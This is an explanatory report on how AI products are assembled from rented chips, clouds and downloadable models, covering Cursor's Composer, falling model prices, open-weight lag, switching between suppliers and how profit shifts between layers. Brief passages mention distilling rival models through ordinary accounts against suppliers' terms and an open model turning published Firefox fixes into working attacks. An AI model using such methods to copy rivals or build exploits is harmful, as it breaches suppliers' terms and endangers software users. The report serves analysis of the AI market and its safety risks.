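# Market concentration and supplier influence over norms when AI is built from commodity components

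## What would it mean to build advanced AI from commodity components?

Building advanced AI from commodity components means assembling it from parts that many firms can buy, rent or download, instead of making every part within one company. A firm working this way rents computing power by the hour, downloads a model that another company trained, buys or gathers data, and connects these parts with mostly free software. This lets far more companies build advanced AI than could afford to do everything themselves, but it also makes each of them dependent on suppliers, the firms that sell or give away the parts. Suppliers set prices and sometimes want others to follow their rules.

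### From chips to applications

"AI stack" is the industry's term for the chain of inputs behind an AI product, and each step is called a layer. Upstream layers are closer to the raw inputs, and downstream layers are closer to the final user. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a law-journal article on competition in the sector, divides the stack into four layers: hardware, cloud computing, models and applications.

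Companies in the hardware layer sell processors to cloud companies and large AI laboratories. These are chiefly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do the arithmetic of training and running models. Nvidia designs the leading GPUs, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes them. The Dutch firm ASML charges up to $200 million for each of the machines that print the finest circuits. All three companies depend on raw materials from mines and refineries.

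Cloud companies, the largest of which are Amazon, Microsoft and Google, put processors in data centres and rent them, along with storage and networking, to anyone who wants to train or run a model.

The model layer is messier, with some firms collecting, cleaning and selling data and others training general-purpose models that customers then adapt. Customers can use such a model through an application programming interface (API), paying for each request while the model stays on the supplier's machines. If the model is open-weight, they can instead download its trained parameters from a hub and run or alter them at will.

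Applications such as ChatGPT are the part of AI that the public sees. In the article's example, ChatGPT used OpenAI's model GPT-4, which ran in Microsoft's cloud on chips that Nvidia designed and TSMC made.

The AI supply chain is less linear than a division into four layers suggests. In *AI Supply Chains*, a talk on mapping these dependencies, Cen (2025) described data, models, staff and capital flowing among firms in many directions, with models feeding other models. For example, one firm turns another developer's base model into a summarising tool, which a third firm turns into hiring software. When many firms rely on the same few suppliers, a single failure can spread widely, and it becomes hard to assign responsibility for a bad outcome.

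### When a part counts as a commodity

A commodity is a good whose versions buyers treat as interchangeable, so sellers compete mainly on price. Wheat of a given grade is a standard example, because a miller does not care which farm grew it. Few parts of the AI stack are as interchangeable as wheat, but interchangeability comes in degrees, and a rough way to measure it is to see how many customers a seller loses after a small price increase. If two clouds rent out the same chip at $3.00 an hour and one raises its price to $3.15, the chip-hour is a commodity if nearly all of that cloud's customers leave. If only one in ten leaves, the others are usually staying because of switching costs, such as having to move data, rewrite software or retrain staff.

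A part can be on open sale without being a commodity. Many firms can order an Nvidia processor, but code written closely around it will not run unchanged on a competitor's chip, so buyers do not treat the two as interchangeable. Whether a part is a commodity also depends on the buyer. Two models may be perfect substitutes for a firm that wants its email summarised, but not for one that has spent a year tuning its product to one of them.

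### One laboratory, or many parts

In the older picture of advanced AI, a single laboratory builds a single very capable system and makes nearly everything that goes into it. Google comes closest among existing firms. TechTalks' *How the AI arms race moved from smart models to full-stack infrastructure* describes it as the only one "entirely native to all four layers": it designs its own processors, runs one of the three largest clouds, trains the Gemini models and puts them into its search engine and office software. Even Google relies on outside factories to make its processors, so no existing firm fully fits this picture.

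The idea of building advanced AI from components is older than the present market. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argued that writers had modelled advanced AI too closely on a mind. Drexler proposed to analyse AI systems by the tasks they perform for clients, which he called "services". A broad service typically works by coordinating narrower ones. Companies already divide work among people in this way. Organic chemistry and financial management share so little knowledge that there is no gain in having one person learn both, and Drexler expects the same to hold for machines. In one of his examples, the managing component of a translation system sent fragments of sentences to a few small networks out of a pool of thousands, and the networks came to specialise without being assigned specialities.

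Drexler reasons that if general intelligence is the ability to acquire new abilities, then it is also a service, that of developing new services. AI research consists of many loosely connected tasks, which developers can automate piece by piece. General capability would then belong to the whole pool of services, with no need for a single all-purpose agent that rewrites itself. The pool could be used to build such an agent, but Drexler sees little reason to do so.

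Drexler's claim is about how capable systems divide up their work. It doesn't predict many competing companies, since one company could own every service in the pool. He considers the automation of research compatible with both weak and strong centralisation, and warns that fast progress with proprietary tools could open wide gaps between a leader and everyone else.

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, hypothesizes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) may first appear as a "patchwork". The paper defines AGI as a system able to do any task that people routinely do. A patchwork is a network of agents that pass work to one another and together cover the full range of tasks, though no single agent is general. The paper gives the example of a financial report that no agent in the network could produce alone. Agent A takes the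 job and sends Agent B to search for news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D runs code on them to find trends, and Agent A writes up the result.

The main reason to build advanced AI from commodity components is cost. Frontier models are expensive for ordinary jobs, so businesses choose cheaper ones that are good enough, which creates demand for many specialised agents and for software to route work among them. Connecting these agents also has to be cheap, so Tomašev and colleagues put great weight on shared protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's Agent2Agent, which let agents find and use one another's tools. The network will stay sparse if connecting agents remains costly, but if the cost falls close to zero, connections could multiply faster than anyone builds safeguards for them.

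Tomašev and colleagues present advanced AI built from commodity components as a possibility worth preparing for, and they support it more with argument and analogy than with measurement. Part of their case is now dated. They point to the patchy abilities of individual models, most of which could not complete software tasks longer than about three hours. By late 2026 leading agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more, and a model with fewer gaps has less need for specialists to fill them. The argument from cost holds up better, but a large laboratory can sell small, cheap models alongside its big one, so the cheap specialist need not come from a different firm. They also note that the cooperating agents might all be copies of one base model, in which case a large market of agents could still depend on a single supplier.

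### A product made of bought parts

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, sells a coding model called Composer 2.5. The model is far from general intelligence, but it shows what building from existing components involves. Cursor states on its product page, *Composer*, and in its launch post that it started from Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor's researchers built Composer 2, an earlier version with the same base model as Composer 2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, confirms that Composer 2.5 followed the same method. The researchers chose Kimi K2.5 as the base after comparing candidate models on how well they predicted Cursor's own code, how much they knew about coding, how well they kept track of changing values, and how efficiently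 they ran. They then trained it further on a large body of data, mostly code, before using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions and the training strengthens whatever worked.

On Cursor's internal benchmark, which draws on its own engineers' sessions, the score rose from 36.0 for the base model, Kimi K2.5, to 61.3 for Composer 2. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 63.9. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test, Composer 2 scored 73.7. The size of that gain depends on which base score is used, since Cursor measured Kimi K2.5 at 65.1 with its own tooling and Moonshot reported 73.0. The added training seems to have fitted the model very well to Cursor's kind of work while improving its general coding skill less.

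The commercial motive is fairly clear. Cursor competes with Anthropic and OpenAI while also reselling access to their models, as The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) points out. The standard version of Composer 2.5 costs $0.50 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $2.50 per million output tokens, a tenth of the prices The Decoder listed in March 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

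The technical report suggests that the parts varied widely in how much of a commodity they were. Cursor moved updated model weights between regions through what its researchers call "commodity cloud storage", and the practice environments ran on whatever mix of ordinary processors was available. But the team wrote its low-level training code exclusively for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. Fireworks AI ran the model during reinforcement learning, a service that was replaceable but still needed careful fitting. Kimi K2.5 sends each token through a few of its many internal sub-networks, and tiny numerical differences could make Fireworks' system and Cursor's route the same token differently, so the engineers had Cursor's trainer replay the routing from Fireworks' system.

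The base model is partly a commodity. Cursor's researchers tried their further training on a smaller model from Alibaba's Qwen family and it behaved predictably, which suggests that the recipe would carry over to another base. But Cursor also reports that 85 percent of the computation behind Composer 2.5 went into its own training on top of Kimi. That figure may suggest independence from Moonshot, Kimi's developer, but it is also a rough measure of the computation needed to switch, because Cursor would have to repeat most of that training on a new base.

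Although the model was free to download, Moonshot said that Cursor used it through Fireworks under "an authorized commercial partnership" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Cursor had not named the base model when it launched Composer 2, and Moonshot made its statement only after others had reported the connection. Cen found that this sort of opacity is common and that confidentiality clauses hide many dependencies.

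Cursor is already moving away from being built on commodity components. SpaceX has bought its maker, and Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* that Cursor took the name Grok Build at the end of November 2026. Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm are training the next model from scratch.

### Counting sellers

The usual measure of how few firms hold a market is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI). It takes each firm's market share in percent, squares it, and adds up the squares:

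$$\text{HHI} = s_1^2 + s_2^2 + \dots + s_n^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squares of firms' percentage market shares. For four firms with shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent, it is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with n equal firms scores 10,000/n. Dividing 10,000 by the index therefore gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same concentration, which is about 3.3 in this example. Squaring gives large firms more weight, so the largest firm here has 40 percent of sales but contributes 53 percent of the index. US agencies call a market above 1,800 highly concentrated, a threshold that corresponds to between five and six equal firms.

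The HHI measures concentration in one layer at a time, which is a serious limitation for AI. If ten coding tools each have a tenth of the market, their HHI is 1,000, which looks healthy. But if all ten run on the same base model, the HHI for the models behind them is 10,000. An HHI value therefore means little until one knows which layer it describes.

### Norms and how they travel

A norm is a practice that most firms in a market follow, so one firm's rule, however strict, is not yet a norm. AI norms come in three kinds, and the Composer report contains a small example of a practice that could become a norm of each kind.

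A technical standard specifies how parts fit together. Examples include the protocols that connect agents to tools and the number formats that Cursor's training code shares with Nvidia's chips. A limit on use restricts what customers may do with a product. When Cursor's researchers ran OpenAI's models on a public benchmark for comparison, OpenAI's safety filters blocked five of the tasks for GPT-5.4 and three for an older model, and Cursor scored the blocked tasks as zero. A safety procedure governs how a developer works. For example, Cursor routes all internet traffic from its practising agents through a filter to keep their mistakes from reaching the outside world.

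The refused tasks show one way such practices spread, from supplier to customer. The supplier writes its rule into a contract or builds it into the product, and whoever buys the product gets the rule with it. Rules spread less this way when the product is closer to a commodity, because a customer who dislikes a rule will switch suppliers if another sells an equivalent part.

The other route is imitation between rivals, which requires no contract. A firm copies what others do because it works, because customers have come to expect it, or because being the only one without it looks bad. Firms copy selectively. Cursor's team dropped one term from a popular training formula after another group's paper showed that it introduced a bias. They decided against a different published technique, for handling attempts that run too long, after seeing no benefit from it in small trials. Technical improvements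 spread easily under that kind of scrutiny. A safety procedure that slows a firm down and mostly benefits other people spreads less easily, unless customers, insurers or governments give the firm its own reason to adopt it.

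## How interchangeable are AI models today?

In late 2026, how easily a firm can switch AI models, and so escape a supplier's rules, depends on the task. Models a few months behind the frontier are close to being a commodity. Many companies offer models that are good enough for everyday work, and the cost of that work is falling rapidly. Frontier models are much less interchangeable, because one or two companies are usually ahead on the hardest work, and their customers pay several times more per token.

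### The price of a fixed ability

If buyers treated models as interchangeable, competition would push the price of any given ability down towards the cost of running the model. Prices have fallen. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. That cost fell about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In early 2025 a reasoning model from OpenAI scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in doctoral-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

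The cost of an ability falls fastest while the ability is new, dropping 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a level of ability can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology take it away.

That fits the idea that each ability starts out scarce and becomes a commodity, but a falling price doesn't prove it. OpenAI made both models in the GPQA example, and better chips and software can lower prices even with only one seller. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) uses the same data to argue that open models threaten the leading labs less than they seem to, because the labs' own models are also getting cheaper at every level of performance.

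Estimates of how fast AI prices are falling depend heavily on the method. Epoch AI earlier put the decline at between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark score chosen. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, collected 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models from 86 providers and found much slower declines. Prices fell by only about 10 percent a year when each model was tracked separately, as statistical agencies do for software, and by about half after an adjustment for quality. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer reasoning models write so many more tokens. The quality adjustment is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the annual estimate by two-thirds.

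A 13-fold annual drop is a 92 percent fall, far more than 10 percent. Part of the difference comes from the periods and tests each study used, but much of it seems to come from whether the customer is assumed to switch models. The price barely changes for a customer who keeps using the same model, while one who always moves to the cheapest model with the same score sees a drop close to Epoch's figure. Most of the saving therefore goes to buyers who can switch.

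### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models put the most pressure on closed models' prices, since any cloud company with enough processors can run them and sell access. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how long closed models stay ahead by finding the first day a publicly available closed model matched each open-weight model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

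Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it has grown by a day every day since. The lag at release had not fallen steadily over earlier launches. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

In mid-2026 the AI vendor Doubleword expected the gap to close. Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) fitted a straight line to the shrinking lag on a related measure, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and extended it until it reached zero on 3 December 2026. On that date, Raschka counted 93 days.

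In October, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of three other leading closed models at 53 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By December 4, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released stronger models, and Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

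The lag also depends on the subject of the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older open models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found them four to seven months behind, down from the six to ten months it measured through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

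Three months is probably a low estimate of how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason for the difference is that some developers tune their models to the public tests, intentionally or not.

For many purposes, a lag of half a year hardly matters. For example, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users, and the model turned them into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

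### Who switches, and who uses several

Trying a rival's model takes very little work. Many suppliers accept requests in OpenAI's format, and Willison tested Kimi K3.1 Pro by pointing an existing command-line tool at Moonshot's address. In *The Kimi K3 Moment*, Bochinski (2026) describes running the earlier Kimi K3 alongside Claude on ordinary coding work and being unable to tell them apart. In July 2026, Kimi K3 cost $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, while Claude's top model cost $10 and $50. One developer's impression is weak evidence about quality, but it illustrates how a customer comes to switch.

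Some of the best data on switching come from OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. Nicolas (2026), in *The moat is moot*, compiled its figures for paid traffic. Open-weight models' share of tokens rose from 32 percent in January 2026 to 70 percent in October. But closed models still accounted for 72 percent of spending in October, because they cost an average of $0.52 per million tokens, compared with $0.084 for open ones. That was 6.2 times as much, up from 4.3 times in January. Nicolas argues that nobody would pay the higher price if the two kinds of model were interchangeable.

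That argument is mostly right, though the averages mix large models with small ones. The premium would widen even if list prices stayed the same, as long as developers moved only their easiest work to tiny open models. OpenRouter's customers also chose a service built for switching, so they probably switch more readily than a bank with an annual contract.

Business spending data show a similar drift towards cheaper models. *A Change in AI Strategy* (Tunguz, 2026), an essay by a venture capitalist, uses figures from the September 2026 AI Index of Ramp, a firm that manages company spending. Token use had risen 50 percent since July while prices had fallen 41 percent, which implies that total spending fell by about 11 percent. Frontier models' share of tokens slipped from 53 percent in August to the mid-40s, so some of the price fall may come from customers choosing smaller models. Tunguz asks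 whether models have "just reached commodity status", but the same numbers would appear if companies had learned to send each job to the cheapest model that can do it.

Routing jobs between models has become a product. Tunguz describes a small model called Jev that sorts and routes requests for $0.04 per million input tokens. OpenAI has arranged with the hosting company Baseten to resell open-weight models, and Elon Musk has said the Grok assistant will use the best model for a task even if another company made it. A customer that already has two suppliers connected can move work between them in an afternoon. This limits what either supplier can demand, even if the customer never drops one.

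Firms reserve expensive models for a minority of jobs. In Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, compared using frontier AI for everyday work to taking a Ferrari on a grocery run. He said cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less. An unnamed AI investor predicted that open models would eventually handle 95 percent of business queries.

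### What the newest models can do alone

The remaining few percent of queries can be worth a great deal. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often the result is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic's announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for each of the next two models in its table, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent.

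General indices make the same models look much more alike. *The Epoch Brief* for October (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 were tied at 166 on Epoch's capabilities index, with Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra sharing the lead. A few weeks later, the November issue (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a record of 174 for Fable 5.2. Models a few points apart on a broad index can therefore differ twofold in finished freelance work. Judging interchangeability from the index alone would overstate it for customers with hard jobs.

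Fable 5.2 led the general index alone only briefly. Epoch AI reported on November 17, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Only two or three companies sell the newest abilities, but a customer who wants them can often choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

Revenue is further evidence against the commodity view, though weaker. The average closed-model price on OpenRouter fell by more than half between January and October 2026, from $1.21 to $0.52 per million tokens. Over roughly the same period, Anthropic took in $33.2 billion, according to the filing that Nicolas cites. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July, above the $90 billion that expert forecasters had expected for the end of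 the year. But sellers of a commodity can also earn more as its price falls if demand grows fast enough, so the lasting price premium is better evidence that customers see a difference between models.

As long as the best models keep improving, old abilities can become cheap while each new model sells at a premium. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up": a task becomes very cheap once a freely licensed model can do it, but by then the best closed models can do more valuable tasks. Nicolas counts a median release cycle of eight weeks for Anthropic and OpenAI, about half the time that open models need to catch up.

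### Two buyers with the same price list

Suppose only two models are on sale. The cheap one costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, which was Kimi K3.1 Pro's price at launch. The expensive one costs $10 and $50, the July 2026 price of Claude's top model. A job uses 100,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens, so an attempt costs $0.40 on the cheap model and $2.00 on the expensive one. The success rates and repair costs below are invented.

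Suppose an insurer and a design firm are each choosing between a cheap AI model and an expensive one. The insurer wants summaries of claim letters. Both models get 99 percent of them right, and a clerk can fix a bad summary for $2. The design firm wants finished client projects. The cheap model succeeds 20 percent of the time and the expensive one 40 percent, and after a failure the firm pays a freelancer $500 to do the project.

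| | Cheap model | Expensive model |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer, expected cost per job | $0.40 + 0.01 × $2 = $0.42 | $2.00 + 0.01 × $2 = $2.02 |
| Design firm, expected cost per job | $0.40 + 0.80 × $500 = $400.40 | $2.00 + 0.60 × $500 = $302.00 |

The expensive model is worth buying when its extra price is smaller than the failures it prevents:

$$c_H - c_L < (q_H - q_L) \times F$$

$c_H$ and $c_L$ are the costs of an attempt on the expensive and the cheap model, $q_H$ and $q_L$ are their chances of success, and $F$ is the cost of a failure. For the insurer the right-hand side is zero, so it buys the cheap model and would switch to a third supplier to save a cent. For the design firm the right-hand side is $100, while the expensive model costs only $1.60 more. Hard jobs usually need more tokens, but even with twenty times as many, the difference would be only $32. The seller of the expensive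 model could raise its price considerably before losing the design firm, unless a rival laboratory offered the same 40 percent.

Suppose that an open-weight model reaches a 40 percent success rate a few months later. If the expensive model has not improved, the design firm will switch to the open-weight model, as the insurer did. If the expensive model has reached 60 percent by then, the firm faces another $100 difference and keeps paying for it. The insurer does not return to the expensive model in either case, because its task leaves almost no room for improvement. A laboratory that stopped releasing better models would lose the design firm as a customer within about one catch-up period.

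### Why followers catch up

Much of what a laboratory needs to catch up with the leaders is public. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) points to methods that made DeepSeek's 2024–25 models cheap to train, including low-precision arithmetic and a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. DeepSeek described both in public technical reports. Grogan also concluded, in March 2026, that open models had already reached the frontier and that training large models gave no lasting advantage. The Remote Labor Index results and the premium on closed models make that conclusion look premature, but the explanation of how methods spread still holds.

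People who move between companies also take knowledge with them, including knowledge of what didn't work, which papers rarely report. SemiAnalysis, in a history of open models, refers to the "Mistral exodus" of 2023, when researchers left Meta's research laboratory to start the French developer Mistral. Mistral later released open-weight models. It is hard to estimate how many weeks sooner competitors catch up because of such moves.

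Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is the most disputed cause. A developer sends the stronger model a very large number of prompts, keeps the good answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The developer doesn't need access to the stronger model's parameters, and it gets examples of good behaviour that would otherwise have taken a lot of human effort or trial and error to produce. Because an ordinary customer account is enough, it is hard for a supplier to prevent distillation without also getting in the way of paying customers.

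On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September 2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competing models, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, November 2026). Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July.

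In the Reuters report, an unnamed US official said that Washington regards distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with US models, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. None of them offered a measurement, and both sides have reasons to favor their own account.

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 came out, and customers could already use the model through Moonshot's API in October. That is probably too little time to train a model this size from scratch, so copying Fable 5.1's answers could have shaped only the last stages of its training. Moonshot could have distilled older models for longer. But distillation also requires a base model, and the follower needs chips, data and engineering skill to train one.

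### What could hold them back

US chip controls could slow the Chinese developers. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a November 2026 report in The Business Times, cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. In that case, the leading open-weight model might come from Amazon or another American firm, and the lag would be closer to six months than three on Raschka's current figures.

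Closed laboratories may also benefit from having so many users. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could continually train models on customer feedback, most of which developers who give their weights away don't see. It still expects open models to do well in repetitive automation, and treats the long-run outcome as depending more on economics than on ability. Open developers will need money to keep training new models, but other firms can sell the models they give away.

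A laboratory could also keep its best model to itself. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the scores in the comparison earlier with private models. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI hold models far more powerful than their public ones, and that some of their staff are debating whether future frontier models should stay internal (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Outsiders cannot distil a model that they cannot query, so the gap between the best private model and open-weight models could widen. But customers could not buy the private model. Open-weight developers would keep approaching the best model on sale, and the models available to customers would become more interchangeable.

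## Where do profits and market power move when one layer becomes a commodity?

When one layer of the AI stack becomes a commodity, its sellers lose most of their profit. Some of that money goes to customers through lower prices, and much of the rest goes to any neighbouring layer that still has few sellers. Cheap, interchangeable models would therefore enrich a chip company with market power, meaning it can charge well above its costs without losing most of its customers. Cheap chips would also enrich a laboratory whose model has no close substitute.

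### One chip seller and one model seller

Take an AI service in which each unit sold uses one unit of computing. Demand for the service is

$$P = 100 - Q$$

where *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the number of units sold. Nobody buys at $100, and every $1 off the price sells one more unit. A chip seller supplies the computing, which costs it $20 a unit, and charges the model seller a price *w*. The model seller has no other costs.

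If there is only one seller of each kind, the chip seller sets *w* first. The model seller then makes 100 − *Q* − *w* on each unit, and its total profit is highest when it sells (100 − *w*)/2 units. The chip seller can work this out in advance, so it picks the *w* that maximises

$$(w - 20) \times \frac{100 - w}{2}$$

The chip seller's profit peaks at a chip price of $60, halfway between $20 and $100. The model seller then sells 20 units at $80 each. The chip seller makes $40 per unit, or $800 in total, and the model seller makes $20 per unit, or $400.

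Now suppose many firms offer the same model. Competition pushes the final price down to their only cost, the chip price *w*, so customers buy 100 − *w* units. The chip seller's best price is still $60, but customers now pay $60 instead of $80 and buy 40 units instead of 20. The chip seller earns $1,600, and the model firms earn nothing above their costs.

The result also holds in reverse. If many firms sell identical chips at $20 and only one firm has a good model, that firm charges $60, sells 40 units and makes a profit of $1,600, compared with $400 when it had to buy chips from a monopolist.

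| | Final price | Units sold | Chip profit | Model profit | Buyers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chip seller, one model seller | $80 | 20 | $800 | $400 | $200 |
| One chip seller, many model sellers | $60 | 40 | $1,600 | $0 | $800 |
| Many chip sellers, one model seller | $60 | 40 | $0 | $1,600 | $800 |
| Many sellers of both | $20 | 80 | $0 | $0 | $3,200 |

The buyers' gain is the difference between the most that customers would have paid and what they did pay.

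The chip seller gains $800 when models become a commodity, twice what the model seller loses. The extra $400 comes from sales that the model seller's markup had prevented. When the model seller raised its price to $80, it ignored the $40 that each lost sale cost the chip seller. Economists call this double marginalisation, because two sellers in a row each add a margin, and they usually credit the analysis to Joseph Spengler's 1950 article on vertical integration. Spengler argued that a merger of two such firms could lower prices. In this example, a single owner of both layers would charge $60.

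The chip seller also doubles its profit without raising its price, so anyone who tracks only chip prices would miss its growing market power.

The example assumes that the chip seller sets a price and the model seller either accepts or refuses it. A very large customer can bargain, and would keep more of the profit. The example also assumes that each unit needs a fixed amount of computing. Developers can respond to expensive chips by writing more efficient software, which limits how much a chip seller can charge.

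### Making complements cheap

Businesses have turned this result into a strategy. In *Strategy Letter V* (Joel on Software, 2002), the programmer Joel Spolsky explained it using complements, which are products that people buy together, such as cars and petrol. Demand for a product rises when its complements get cheaper, and their lowest lasting price is the one they reach when many firms sell indistinguishable versions. Spolsky concluded that "smart companies try to commoditize their products' complements."

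The history of the personal computer contains two examples of this. IBM built its PC from off-the-shelf parts and published the details of how they connected, so that other companies could make memory cards, drives and printers for it. Add-ins became cheap and demand for PCs grew. But Microsoft had licensed its operating system to IBM non-exclusively, and it sold the same system to the hundreds of companies that copied the PC. The PC then became a commodity with very thin margins, and Microsoft earned more each time PC prices fell.

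A company can also carry the strategy too far. Spolsky criticised Sun Microsystems, a hardware maker, for promoting free software while promoting Java, which let programs run on anyone's hardware. Together, these pushed both software and hardware, the layers where Sun might have made money, towards commodity prices, as in the bottom row of the table.

The essay *Laws of Tech* suggests that Spolsky probably got the idea from *Information Rules*, a 1999 book by the economists Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian. Clayton Christensen, the business scholar known for his work on disruptive innovation, reached a similar view by studying how industries change. He argued that when standard connections between parts turn one stage of production into a commodity, good profits tend to appear at a neighbouring stage where products still aren't good enough and firms compete to improve them. He called this the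 conservation of attractive profits, which overstates it a little, since total profit can change. In the worked example, it rises from $1,200 to $1,600 when one layer becomes competitive and falls to zero when both do.

AI companies appear to be using the strategy in several directions. Meta, for example, gave away its Llama models. Korinek and Vipra (2024) explain in *Concentrating Intelligence* that Meta earns its money from social media advertising, so a free model did not undercut its main business and helped the people who make content for its platforms. Meta was also late to language models, and the first Llama was well behind the best when it came out in February 2023, so few people would have paid for it. The licence excluded companies with more than 700 million monthly users, which kept rival social networks from benefiting.

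Nvidia has done something similar with clouds. In 2023, Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* described how Nvidia gave newer cloud companies such as CoreWeave preferential access to scarce chips to make the cloud market more competitive. Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, says in Sequoia Capital's *Why Hardware-Software Co-Design Is AI's Real 100x* that the effort continues, with Nvidia's chief executive bankrolling small clouds to keep the market from depending on a few giants. If many clouds rent out the same chips, none of them can charge much of a markup or press Nvidia hard for a discount. The tactic has limits, though. Microsoft soon signed a deal to use CoreWeave's capacity to serve OpenAI, so some of the new supply went to one of the giants.

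Laboratories want cheaper chips for the same reason. *Anthropic & OpenAI Use AI to Design AI Chips* (Parekh, 2026) reports that OpenAI has designed a chip called Jalapeño with help from its own models, and that Anthropic has told investors about a 15-person chip team. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are building both chips and models.

Spolsky thought software firms had the easier task in a contest like this, because a thin layer of code can make different machines look the same to a program, but hardware can't make two programs interchangeable to someone who is used to one of them. AI has partly reversed this, since most applications can change models more easily than they can switch away from Nvidia's chips. For now, Nvidia can therefore benefit from competition between models more easily than the laboratories can benefit from competition between chips.

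### Why identical products can have few sellers

A commodity can have few producers if entering the market requires a large investment. Wheat has many producers, but wheat farmers do not have to spend a billion dollars before they grow their first bushel. The cost of training a model is sunk, meaning that a firm cannot recover it by leaving the market.

Suppose that two firms have trained identical models, that chips cost $20 a unit and that customers buy from whichever firm is cheaper. Each firm gains by undercutting the other until the price reaches $20. At that price they cover the cost of running the models but recover none of the cost of training them. Economists call this Bertrand competition. A firm that expects this outcome will not train a second model, so the first firm has a monopoly and charges $60.

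Competition is milder if each firm has to decide in advance how much capacity to build, because a firm with full data centres has no reason to cut its price. With *n* firms of this kind, each one earns

$$\left(\frac{80}{n+1}\right)^2$$

before paying for training. That comes to $1,600 for a single firm, about $711 each for two, $400 each for three and $256 each for four. If training costs $300, the market can support three firms, and a fourth would lose money. If training costs $900, it can support only one.

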